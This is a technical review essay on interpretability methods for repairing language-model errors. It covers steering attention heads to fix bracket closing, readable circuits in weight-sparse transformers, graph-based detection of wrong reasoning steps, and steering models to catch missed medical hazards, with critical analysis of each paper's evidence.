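RASteer, which Rai and colleagues based on this idea, ranks heads by the number of lengths on which they are accurate. It breaks ties by F1 score, which is higher for heads that often promote a token when it is correct and rarely when it isn't. It then multiplies the top heads' outputs by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, chosen on separate prompts. The heads and the factor stay the same for every token of every input, since nobody knows in advance how many brackets a line will need. Rai and colleagues scale the outputs while the model runs, a kind of intervention known as steering, but multiplying each head's output matrix by the factor once would have the same effect, so the steering could become a permanent weight edit that requires no extra computation.

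| Model | Parameters (billions) | Three brackets, before | Four brackets, before | Four brackets, after | Heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.12 | 49 | 0 | no substantial gain | up to 60 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.35 | 93 | 0 | about 100 | 10 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 | 88 | 0 | about 100 | 10 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | about 100 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 6.9 | 100 | 83 | about 100 | 5 |
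| Llama2-7b | 7 | 100 | 1 | about 100 | 10 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 7 | 98 | 87 | about 100 | 5 |

*Accuracy in percent. For GPT-2 Medium, another passage of the paper says that more than ten heads were necessary.*

With enough heads strengthened, accuracy on three brackets also reached about 100 percent in every model. The models were already almost perfect on one and two brackets and stayed so, so RASteer does not simply push every answer toward more brackets. Strengthening only neurons helped little, especially in the small models.

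The held-out test is weaker than it looks because its lines differ from the ones used for the ranking only in the three-digit number, which doesn't affect the brackets. The 600 test prompts are therefore close to four prompts repeated with different numbers. This may be why GPT-2 XL scores 0 on three brackets while the much smaller GPT-2 Medium scores 93. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the method's effectiveness.

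The explanation is also less well supported than the repair. GPT-2 Medium and Llama2-7b each have only two heads that qualify as sound mechanisms, so eight of the ten heads that fixed each model's errors were accurate on only one length. Perhaps the right and wrong answers were already close, and strengthening these heads was enough to change the outcome. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads brought accuracy to about 100 percent, so the repair doesn't depend on one particular set. Weakening the supposedly faulty components would test the interference directly, but Rai and colleagues report no such experiment.

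They compared RASteer's ranking with one based on activation patching. In models with more than a billion parameters, both rankings found heads worth strengthening. In smaller models, the heads chosen by patching mostly failed. In GPT-2 Medium, adding five of them to the ten good heads cut accuracy from about 100 percent to 4 percent. Those five work at earlier tokens and cannot affect the output directly. A head can evidently matter for a task and still be a bad one to amplify. Causal selection did better in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026), where heads chosen by causal effect steered refusal, sycophancy and writing style better than heads chosen with probes. However, RASteer's ranking is not a probe, because it measures what a head adds to the output.

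### Effects on other tasks

Rai and colleagues tested general coding ability with 20 heads strengthened, using HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. CodeLlama's score fell from 30.48 to 29.87 percent, a loss of one problem, while Pythia's rose from 10.36 to 10.97 percent, a gain of one. Llama2 gained nine problems, rising from 11.58 to 17.07 percent. Strengthening up to 60 heads lowered CodeLlama's and Pythia's scores by 1 to 1.5 percent. These totals show only net changes, so a model could have lost some problems and gained others. The paper also doesn't report how many of the failures involved brackets, so the benefit for ordinary code is unknown.

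The method transferred to arithmetic with mixed results. The prompts combined two numbers of up to 500 with one of the four basic operations, and RASteer strengthened 30 heads. Pythia-6.9b improved most, from 14.41 to 34.66 percent on multiplication and from 19.91 to 34.75 percent on division. Llama3-8b, which started out much better, gained 6 points on multiplication and 2 or less on the other operations, with the smallest gain, 0.09 points, on subtraction. GPT-2 XL stayed at 0 on addition and subtraction, which is expected if the method can only amplify an existing ability. The percentages fit a test of 1,200 problems per operation but not the 350 that the paper describes, so the size of the test is unclear.

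### Training a model with few connections

RASteer adjusts how much a head contributes but doesn't explain how the head computes its output. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code in a way that made their circuits readable to people. In an ordinary (dense) model, nearly every weight is nonzero, and a single neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations (superposition). After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, so that each neuron ended up with only a few connections. The share of nonzero weights shrank gradually, typically over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

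They then wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. For each task, a pruning procedure searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could still do the task while every other unit stayed fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted the training text equally well. Removing a circuit's units from the full model severely damaged performance on the task.

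### A bracket counter that takes an average

The circuit for closing lists works in three steps. An opening bracket first activates three channels, which are single coordinates of the residual stream. A head in layer 2 then combines them into one signal and averages it over the text so far, because the head attends to all earlier tokens about equally. It writes the average, which represents nesting depth, to another channel. A head in layer 4 promotes the double closing bracket if this depth is above a threshold.

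The simplified circuit has seven nodes and four connections, but the channels involved have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the units that Gao and colleagues left out of the description have another 1,217. Each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day. They think this one would be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

The model can close the wrong number of brackets because its depth signal is an average rather than a count. With b opening brackets among n tokens, the signal is proportional to b/n, so it changes with the length of the input even when the nesting stays the same. Suppose the model closes two brackets when the signal is above 0.15 and one when it is below. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens gives 0.10, and a nested list with two in ten gives 0.20, so the model closes both lists correctly. But if the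 nested list grows to 20 tokens with no new brackets, the signal falls to 0.10 and the model closes only one. If a comment before the flat list contains a stray opening bracket, making two in 12 tokens, the signal rises to 0.17 and the model closes two brackets when it should close one.

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of failure from the circuit and then produced them in the model. On long lists, the error correlated with the strength of the depth channel in the unpruned model. The same lists caused errors in dense models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had analyzed.

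They did not report a repair, and the follow-up studies discussed below address other questions. The circuit suggests that rescaling would not be enough, because the fault is the division by n and no fixed threshold works for every length. Lowering the threshold in the example to 0.09 would fix the nested list of 20 tokens, but the short flat list, at 0.10, would then get two brackets. A repair has to make the circuit compute a count instead of an average. CodeLlama's error is easier to correct because one of its heads already gives the right answer, at least on short lines.

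### How far to trust the circuits

A circuit that performs a task after pruning may still differ from what the full model does. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) trained two-layer models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. About 30 units were enough for more than 95 percent accuracy. In another experiment, a model had to choose between "him" and "her" in sentences about two people. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81 percent of the time, but many of the circuits pruned from it on mixed-gender pairs were almost always wrong.

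Drori blames the pruning procedure, not sparse training. He says he may have worsened the problem by setting removed units to zero instead of using averages, as Gao and colleagues had. The bracket circuit is better supported than his examples because it correctly predicted the unpruned model's behaviour on inputs unlike those used for pruning.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how much of a sparse model people can understand without choosing a task first. They switched off single MLP weights, had a language model write a short rule for when each one matters, and tested the rule on new text. The rules held up for 15.0 percent of the nonzero weights sampled from one of Gao's models, compared with 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. In a more closely matched pair trained on the same stories,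 the figures were 9.6 percent for the sparse model and 1.5 percent for the dense one. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in Gao's model still have no simple rule.

### What readability costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable capability. This is partly because the nonzero weights in sparse models are scattered across each matrix, which makes poor use of circuits designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 processor, those circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

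In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but also makes predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this as an open problem. The models in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a testbed for interpretability methods, have five layers and a width of 256, and are trained on very simple stories.

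Gao and colleagues also tried to extend this work to existing dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. In a test on a four-layer dense model, they changed the sparse model's channel that records whether a string began with a single or a double quote, then translated the change through a bridge. This steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with the other quote. A second test, on whether a line should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the tests altered correct behaviour instead of repairing an error.

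In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a dense weight matrix W by a product AB of two mostly zero matrices, instead of training a sparse model. Each column of A, with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and an experimenter can switch off each unit separately. They replaced one matrix at a time in models up to Qwen3.5-27B, and all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. The replacements matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1 percent of the data. They were used to extract circuits, not to correct errors.

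### Correcting a dense model or building a sparse one

RASteer is the more practical of the two approaches for someone who already has a 7-billion-parameter model. It needs a few hundred labelled prompts for each kind of answer, and Rai and colleagues ran their experiments on a single A100 processor. But its user has to know which errors to test for. Testing accuracy on short lines from one template would never have revealed a failure that appears only in long lists, whereas studying the sparse circuit made it possible to predict that failure before anyone had observed it.

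A small sparse model could therefore be a source of test cases for larger dense ones. Long nested expressions and stray brackets in comments would be good tests for CodeLlama after RASteer. Its best head may handle them because it attends to an unclosed function instead of averaging over the whole text, but the other strengthened heads may not.

Whether sparse training is worthwhile also depends on how hard dense models are to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that a computation in an ordinary model can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features, and they trace circuits directly through the neurons. The 0.4 percent figure for Pythia-70m is for individual weights, so a dense model may be much easier to interpret neuron by neuron than weight by weight.

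## Detecting wrong reasoning steps from the graph of active features

RASteer corrects a known kind of error at a known place, the end of a line of code. When a model writes out its reasoning, any step can be wrong, so the wrong step has to be found first. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to find wrong steps in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's reasoning by examining the computation behind each step. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), first published in October 2025, builds a graph of the features active at the end of a step and reduces it to a list of numbers, which a classifier uses to judge whether the step is wrong. The researchers also used the graphs to correct two wrong steps.

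### What an attribution graph contains

Like the fact editor SCAN, CRV uses transcoders. CRV replaces each MLP in the model with a transcoder trained to imitate it. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active for any token.

An attribution graph describes how these features produced the output for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. The number on each edge is how much one node contributed to another. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the method freezes attention patterns, normalisation factors and the on-off state of each feature at their values from that run. The rest of the computation is then linear, so contributions add up. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), one backward pass per node is enough to compute all the edges that lead into it.

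Suppose a model is evaluating 7 * ((5 + 9) + 7). It has worked out that 5 + 9 = 14 and is about to begin its next step with "Add" or "Multiply". In this invented example, two features are active.

| Contribution from | To the addition feature | To the multiplication feature |
|---|---|---|
| Token "+" | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Token "*" | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| Resulting activation | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Each unit of the addition feature adds 1.0 to the score of "Add", and each unit of the multiplication feature adds 0.9 to the score of "Multiply". The addition feature is active at 2.0 and the multiplication feature at 3.0, so their edges into the output carry 2.0 and 2.7, and the model wrongly writes "Multiply". The token "*" contributed 2.5 of the multiplication feature's 3.0 units, so the path from that token accounts for 2.25 of the 2.7, or 83 percent. Pruning the graph of "Multiply" to the paths that carry 80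 percent of the influence leaves only that path, which has three nodes and two edges. Setting the multiplication feature to zero would make the model write "Add".

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph does not show why a head attended to one token and not another. If the fault is in how a head attends, the graph shows only the effects of that fault.

### From graph to verdict

Zhao and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 feature nodes in each graph and pruned it by influence. They then calculated summary figures, such as the number of active features, their mean and maximum activation, and the number active in each layer. Other figures describe the connections, such as the density (the share of possible edges that exist, 2 of 6 in the example) and the length of the shortest path from input to output. They also included the probability and uncertainty of the next token. The classifier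 combines many small decision trees trained on labelled steps.

The steps came from the model's own solutions to random arithmetic and Boolean expressions with three to ten operators, and to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For the random expressions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged each step, and a program checked whether the remaining expression still had the right value. The researchers kept only steps on which the two agreed, and discarded everything after the first wrong step. The GSM8K labels came from the Llama model alone. On about 700 steps from the random expressions, its labels matched human annotators' labels 84.1 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 87.3 percent of the time.

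| Tested on | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 75.87 | 61.58 | 45.77 | 65.18 | 58.81 |
| Arithmetic | 69.59 | 92.47 | 55.11 | 90.51 | 76.45 |
| GSM8K | 44.37 | 57.04 | 70.17 | 70.62 | 62.55 |

*AUROC in percent, the chance that the detector scores a random wrong step above a random right one; 50 is guessing.*

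CRV is good at detecting arithmetic errors and moderately good at detecting the other two kinds. The Boolean result is the least certain because only 0.2 percent of those steps are wrong, so the test set contains only about 50 errors. The best alternative to CRV on the Boolean task was the probability of the model's most likely next token. On the other two tasks, the best alternative was an "energy" score calculated from the model's scores for all tokens. Neither alternative needs training.

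The classifier transfers poorly. After training on arithmetic, it did worse on GSM8K than the energy score, even though GSM8K problems are largely arithmetic. Two transfers scored below 50, which is worse than random guessing. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance, except on Boolean logic. CRV therefore seems to learn what errors look like in one kind of task, and its user needs labelled errors from the task at hand.

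### How many flags are false alarms

A detector's usefulness depends on how common errors are, which AUROC does not take into account. To catch 95 percent of the arithmetic errors, CRV must also flag 37.09 percent of the correct steps. In this dataset 1.2 percent of steps are wrong, so 10,000 steps contain 120 wrong ones and 9,880 correct ones. CRV would flag 114 of the wrong steps and 3,664 of the correct ones, so only 3.0 percent of the flagged steps would be wrong.

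The best competing method has a false alarm rate of 63.33 percent and would reach a precision of 1.8 percent. On GSM8K, 6.6 percent of steps are wrong, and CRV flags 79.61 percent of the correct steps. Its precision there is 7.8 percent, while flagging every step would give a precision of 6.6 percent.

CRV is more precise when it is set to catch fewer errors. Averaged over all levels of strictness, its precision on arithmetic is about 29 percent. A random forest, another classifier built from decision trees, raised this to 44 percent using the same graphs. That would be enough to collect examples of errors for study, but not to check every step of a solution.

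Wrong steps are probably more common in ordinary use than the 1.2 percent rate here. Llama got between 5 and 47 percent of the arithmetic expressions wrong, depending on their length, and 23 percent on average. If these rates hold for all 40,000 expressions, about 9,250 solutions should contain a first wrong step, but the dataset has only about 1,900. Requiring two labels to agree seems to have removed most of the errors, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is more likely to remove ambiguous ones. A higher rate of wrong steps would raise precision, but many of those steps would also be harder to recognise.

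### Whether detection needs a graph

Zhao and colleagues also trained simple probes on the model's activations, which scored only about 54 on arithmetic. Probes did much better in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025), detecting errors in Gemma 2 2B's three-digit addition with over 90 percent accuracy on data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A yes-or-no detector with that accuracy on such data has an AUROC of over 90.

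The difference may come from where the probes read. Sun and colleagues read the activations at the equals sign, just before the model writes the result. In one version, one probe predicts the first digit the model will write, another predicts the correct first digit, and a disagreement between them signals an error. The probes in the CRV study read an average over the whole step. For Boolean logic and GSM8K, they worked best at the embedding layer, before the model has computed anything. Sun and colleagues used a different model and an easier task, so their results don't prove that probes are as good as graphs. But the advantage of graphs remains doubtful until someone tries well-placed probes on the CRV data.

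Sun's probes also transferred better. After training on bare sums, they detected errors with over 80 percent accuracy in written solutions to addition-only word problems. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected up to 11 percent of the wrong steps without spoiling any right ones. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) uses two probes at the last layer to correct digits while the model writes them. One reads the sum of the current column and the other estimates the carry. In 47 + 38, the tens column adds up to 7, so the tens digit can only be 7 or 8, and any other digit is an error.

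CRV's results also suggest that the connections between features matter least. Leaving out all the statistics on connections lowered AUROC on arithmetic from 92.47 to 90.89, compared with 89.62 without the general statistics, which include the next token's probability, and 88.31 without activations and influence. A plain list of active features might therefore do nearly as well as a graph.

Later work on graph structure has produced mixed results. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the graphs of 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers that Gemma 3 4B gave about images, and found only slight differences. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) used similar graph statistics to predict how accurately a probe can read a concept at each layer, and they predicted this much better than the layer's depth alone would.

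### Two corrected expressions

Detecting an error does not guarantee that it can be corrected. When models miss medical emergencies, for instance, probes detect errors that steering fails to fix. Zhao and colleagues describe two corrections, both of arithmetic expressions.

The first expression was the one in the example above, (7\*((5+9)+7)). The model correctly found 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 to get 98, added 7, and answered 105. CRV flagged the multiplication. The researchers traced the flag to high activation of a single feature in the last layer, number 91814, which is strongly associated with multiplication. When they reran the step with this feature set to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 * 21 = 147, which is correct. Since the model still multiplied in the last step, either the researchers had stopped setting the feature to zero by then or the model could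 multiply without it.

The second example was (-(5+(4\*9))). The model correctly reached 41, but then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. From CRV's figures, the researchers suspected that a multiplication signal was missing, so they amplified a multiplication feature just before the faulty step. The model then multiplied −1 by 41 and gave the correct answer, −41.

These two successes are the only evidence for correction. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many corrections they tried or whether any failed, and they don't test the same changes on expressions that the model already solved. They also have no control, such as changing a random feature of similar strength. They call the work an exploratory proof of concept, but still conclude that the graph patterns are causally involved in errors, which two selected cases can hardly establish.

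Another reason for caution is that feature 91814 is in the last layer, so it can only change the scores of the next token. The faulty step began with "Multiply" and the corrected one with "Add", so lowering the score of "Multiply" at that point might have worked just as well. Banning that word would be a simple control. If the ban works equally often, the experiment shows that the model can continue correctly from a better first word, but reveals little about why it produced the wrong one.

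One of the two corrections suppresses multiplication and the other strengthens it, so a permanent weight edit that made either change everywhere would probably cause errors of the other kind. The change has to be chosen separately for each step, before the model writes that step. CRV can flag a likely error that early by building the graph at the end of the previous step, but this lowers its AUROC on arithmetic to 85.95.

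### Analysing a replacement model

Zhao and colleagues analyzed the model with transcoders, which only approximates Llama. This matters little for detection, because the classifier only has to predict whether the written step is wrong. Places where the transcoders imitate Llama poorly may even help the classifier, if they coincide with difficult steps.

The difference between the replacement and the original model matters more for correction, because a change that works in the replacement may not work in the original, where the MLP never computes feature 91814 as a separate number. One could test this by subtracting the feature's output vector from the original MLP's output, but the paper does not report such a test. It reports the original model's accuracy on the expressions but not the replacement's, so it is unclear how many errors the two share.

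The researchers describe CRV as a scientific instrument and say that it needs too much computation for routine checking, orders of magnitude more than methods that read only outputs or activations. They trained the transcoders on 32 Nvidia H200 processors using 10 billion tokens of text. Every new reasoning step also requires its own graph. They have released the transcoders, so other users of this model would only have to compute the graphs.

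### Errors that circuits leave out

A graph can help with a correction only if it includes the fault. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this for several published circuits and extraction methods. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bone to", where the answer is "Mary". They kept each circuit of GPT-2 Small active and replaced all other activations with averages. The circuits chose the same name as the full model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong. On most of the prompts the model got wrong, the circuits gave the right answer.

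Zhang and colleagues searched for the parts missing from the circuit that researchers had identified by hand. On new prompts, adding 63 attention-head outputs at particular positions raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, or 137 more errors. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. The errors came partly from the object in the sentence, which should be irrelevant. Replacing what the added heads read from a word like "bone" with what they would have read from "snack" led the circuit to choose the right name in 107 of the 137 cases.

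This is a reason not to look for faults only in a circuit derived from correct behaviour. CRV is less exposed to the problem because it builds a new graph for each step and traces the output the model actually produced. However, pruning the graph could still remove many small influences that together caused the error.

### Why models miss wrong sums they can compute

Small models that can add often fail to notice a wrong sum on their own. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *The Validation Gap*. They gave four models short solutions to problems such as "Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more" and asked whether the reasoning was valid. In some solutions only the sum was wrong ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples"). In others the same wrong number appeared in both the sum and the final answer.

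| Model | Error in the sum only | Same error in the sum and the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5 | 41.0 |

*Percentage of pairs in which the model rejected the wrong solution and also accepted the correct one.*

All four models were always right when completing the sum themselves, but they evidently didn't use this ability to check a solution. Bertolazzi and colleagues found "consistency heads", attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond to whether the digits of the sum match those of the final answer. A solution that repeats its mistake in both places therefore passes the check. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the researchers replaced the attention patterns of six such heads with amplified patterns from a solution whose error the model could detect. They used six random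 heads as a control. Changing the consistency heads made the model notice many more of the repeated errors.

The models compute the correct sum too late to compare it with the written one. A probe could read the correct result from Qwen's activations only in the higher layers, after the consistency heads had run. To make the result available earlier, the researchers took the residual stream from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. All the sums lie between 10 and 19, so the first digit is always 1, and at that point the model is computing which digit should come next. In the incorrect solution 5 + 8 = 16, the vector presumably carries the correct "3" to the position of the "6".

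Bertolazzi and colleagues report an improvement of around 81 percent for Qwen-2.5-1.5B on repeated errors. They presumably mean percentage points, because they describe the gap as effectively closed. Accuracy on solutions with only the sum wrong did not fall markedly. The scoring would also penalize a model that began to reject correct solutions. Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3-Mini improved substantially too, while Llama-3.2-3B gained less. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the simplicity of their method. Llama also doesn't split numbers into single digits, so copying from one digit to the next may not suit it.

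The evidence for this explanation is stronger than the evidence for CRV's two corrections, because the explanation predicted which errors the models would miss and the intervention then reduced the number missed in all four models. But the evidence covers only sums of two single-digit numbers. The intervention also leaves the weights unchanged and requires someone to know where in the text the sum is. It corrects the model's judgement of a solution, but the wrong sum stays in the text until the model or its user acts on that judgement.

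### Correcting the calculation itself

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) used probes to find the layers of Llama 3.2 3B in which errors in the result build up most, then removed these layers one at a time. For multiplication, one removal raised accuracy from 90.38 to 92.91 percent and the other two did not help. For division, all three removals cut errors, by 27 to 64 percent. Removing a layer affects everything else the model does, so this would be practical only if one could restrict it to division problems.

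*A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) instead writes an exact arithmetic circuit into the weights without any training. The modified versions of Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B each solved 1,193 of 1,200 unseen addition, subtraction and multiplication problems with numbers of up to six digits. In eight of the 14 failures across both models, the original model kept writing digits after the circuit had finished.

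In both errors that CRV corrected, the model chose the wrong operation but calculated the result correctly. 7 * 14 is 98, and −1 − 41 is −42, so an exact calculator would not have prevented either error.

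## Four methods compared on missed medical emergencies

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) counted the successes and failures of four methods on a single task. This gives evidence of how often steering succeeds, which the two expressions corrected with CRV don't provide. A language model had to recognise whether a patient's message or a clinical note described a hazard that someone must act on. A probe on the model's activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the best correction method made the model recognise only 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed. It also made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had detected.

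The researchers assembled 400 cases, 144 of them hazards. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The hazards include anaphylaxis and overdoses, but also problems that are rarely emergencies, such as privacy concerns.

The two models were Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts whose activations a user can overwrite. A program counted a hazard as detected if the model's reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this measure, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45 percent) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases (16 percent). Steerling flagged 35 percent of the hazards and 30 percent of the benign cases, so its replies barely distinguished the two.

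### The methods and their controls

In Steerling, Basu and colleagues overwrote the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they trained an SAE on layer 14 and set its 20 most hazard-related features to their average level in detected hazards, or to twice that level.

The other two methods are almost the same. Both take the average activation for detected hazards, subtract the average for missed hazards, scale the difference to length 1, multiply it by a strength and add it to the residual stream at the last token. The researchers call this activation patching at layer 22, although it copies nothing from another run. At layer 23, they call the vector a truthfulness separator vector (TSV).

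| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Detected hazards lost | Random control: fixed | Random control: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Steerling, concepts set to a high level seen in detected hazards | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | none reported | none reported |
| SAE features, either level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Vector at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | none reported | none reported |
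| Vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none reported | none reported |
| TSV at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| TSV at layer 23, strength 5 | net gain of 10 | | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| TSV at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run | not run |

*Steerling's counts cover only the physician-written cases.*

The Steerling results look like noise. Almost all concept activations were already close to zero, so setting 20 of them to zero should have changed little, yet more than half of the detections disappeared. Steerling chose its words by random sampling, so a slight disturbance can change its reply. It had detected 36 percent of these hazards. If a second run had an independent 36 percent chance of flagging each hazard, it would fix about 30 of the 85 misses and lose about 30 of the 47 detections. The random control came close, fixing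 26 misses and losing 29 detections. Running the model again without steering would show how much of the change is due to chance, but Basu and colleagues report no such run.

### An SAE with 1,455 active features

Changing SAE features did not change the verdict on any of the 144 hazards, even when the features were chosen at random. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, since information can bypass a single layer through the residual stream. But by their description they rewrote the residual stream itself, which is the only input to later layers. Adding vectors at layers 22 and 23 did change verdicts in the same model. An imperfect reconstruction of the stream should also have changed a few answers by accident. It seems more likely that the change was tiny or never took effect. Comparing the next-token scores with and without the change could test this.

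The SAE was also poor. It had 16,384 features and was trained on 62,662 token activations, fewer than four per feature. On average, 1,455 features (about 9 percent) were active at once, compared with at most 0.1 percent in CRV's transcoders. More than a fifth of the SAE's features differed significantly between hazards and benign cases, so the top 20 may have had little to do with hazards in particular.

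This leaves open whether a good SAE would have worked. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simpler steering methods, but the closest evidence from triage is discouraging. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues used a published SAE for Gemma 3 4B to change the features that distinguish multiple-choice prompts from free-text ones. This altered at most 2 of 60 answers.

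### What the best correction is worth

With the TSV at strength 10, Qwen caught 19 hazards it had missed before and missed 4 it had caught, a net gain of 15. A split this uneven would rarely arise by chance (p is about 0.003 in a sign test), and at strength 5 the TSV helped while the random vector did harm. But Basu and colleagues built the TSV from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, and strength 10 was the best of five strengths on those same hazards. They also sampled Qwen's original replies at random but made it choose the most probable token during steering, which may explain why even the random vector changed 14 verdicts at strength 1.

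The researchers say they computed specificity, the share of benign cases handled correctly, for every condition, but they report it only for the models without steering. Steering probably added some false alarms. The TSV has a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the direction from benign cases to hazards, so adding it also moves harmless messages toward the hazards.

A correction has no net benefit when it spoils as many right answers as it fixes wrong ones. Qwen handled 216 benign cases correctly, so 15 new false alarms (7 percent) would cancel the gain. The limit is lower in ordinary use, where hazards are rarer. Suppose Qwen receives 10,000 messages like the real ones in the study, including 600 hazards, and detects a quarter of the hazards. At the published rates, steering would fix 108 of the 450 missed hazards and lose 9 of the 150 detected ones, a net gain of 99. Qwen would handle about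 8,500 benign messages correctly, so new false alarms on 1.2 percent of them would cancel the gain. A clinic that considers one missed hazard as bad as ten false alarms could accept new false alarms on about 12 percent of them.

### Whether the model knows the answer

The probe's accuracy was 96 percent and that of Qwen's replies was 70 percent, a gap of 26 points. Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 points between what the model encodes and what it outputs, but they get it by subtracting Qwen's detection rate of 45 percent from the probe's AUROC of 98 percent. These measures differ, because AUROC describes how well the probe's scores rank emergencies above other cases, while a detection rate depends on the chosen threshold.

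Some of that gap comes from the keyword search. The prompt says that a care coordinator has shared the message, so Qwen's replies often recommend contacting the patient's provider, a wording the search didn't recognise. A refined search reduced the missed hazards from 79 to 39, so about half of the errors the four methods were supposed to fix may have been right answers. Basu and colleagues argue that the search treats steered and unsteered replies alike and so doesn't bias the comparison. But the TSV points from replies without a listed phrase to replies with one, so some of its 19 corrections may only be changes in wording.

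Earlier triage tests have also had scoring problems. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared answer formats in six frontier models. On the four cases behind a widely reported failure rate, the models seemed to underestimate the urgency 17 percent of the time in the original format and 50 percent of the time in free text. In every free-text answer scored as a miss, the model recommended seeing a doctor the same day.

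The probe also had an advantage over Qwen because it learned from labelled cases what the physicians counted as a hazard. Qwen had only a short prompt about "any clinical hazard requiring action", which doesn't make clear that a privacy problem counts.

Another difficulty is that the hazards and benign cases came mostly from different sources. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. A probe that detected only the source of a text, and nothing medical, would therefore reach an AUROC of 0.83. It would correctly rank the 67 percent of hazard-benign pairs in which the physician wrote the hazard and the benign case was a real message. It would also correctly rank, on average, half of the 30 percent in which both texts had the same source.

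Recognising the source of each case cannot explain all of the 0.982 AUROC. Even if every wrongly ranked pair consisted of two physician-written cases, the AUROC within those cases would still be about 0.92. For the real messages, which include only 12 hazards, the same reasoning guarantees only that the AUROC is at least 0.70.

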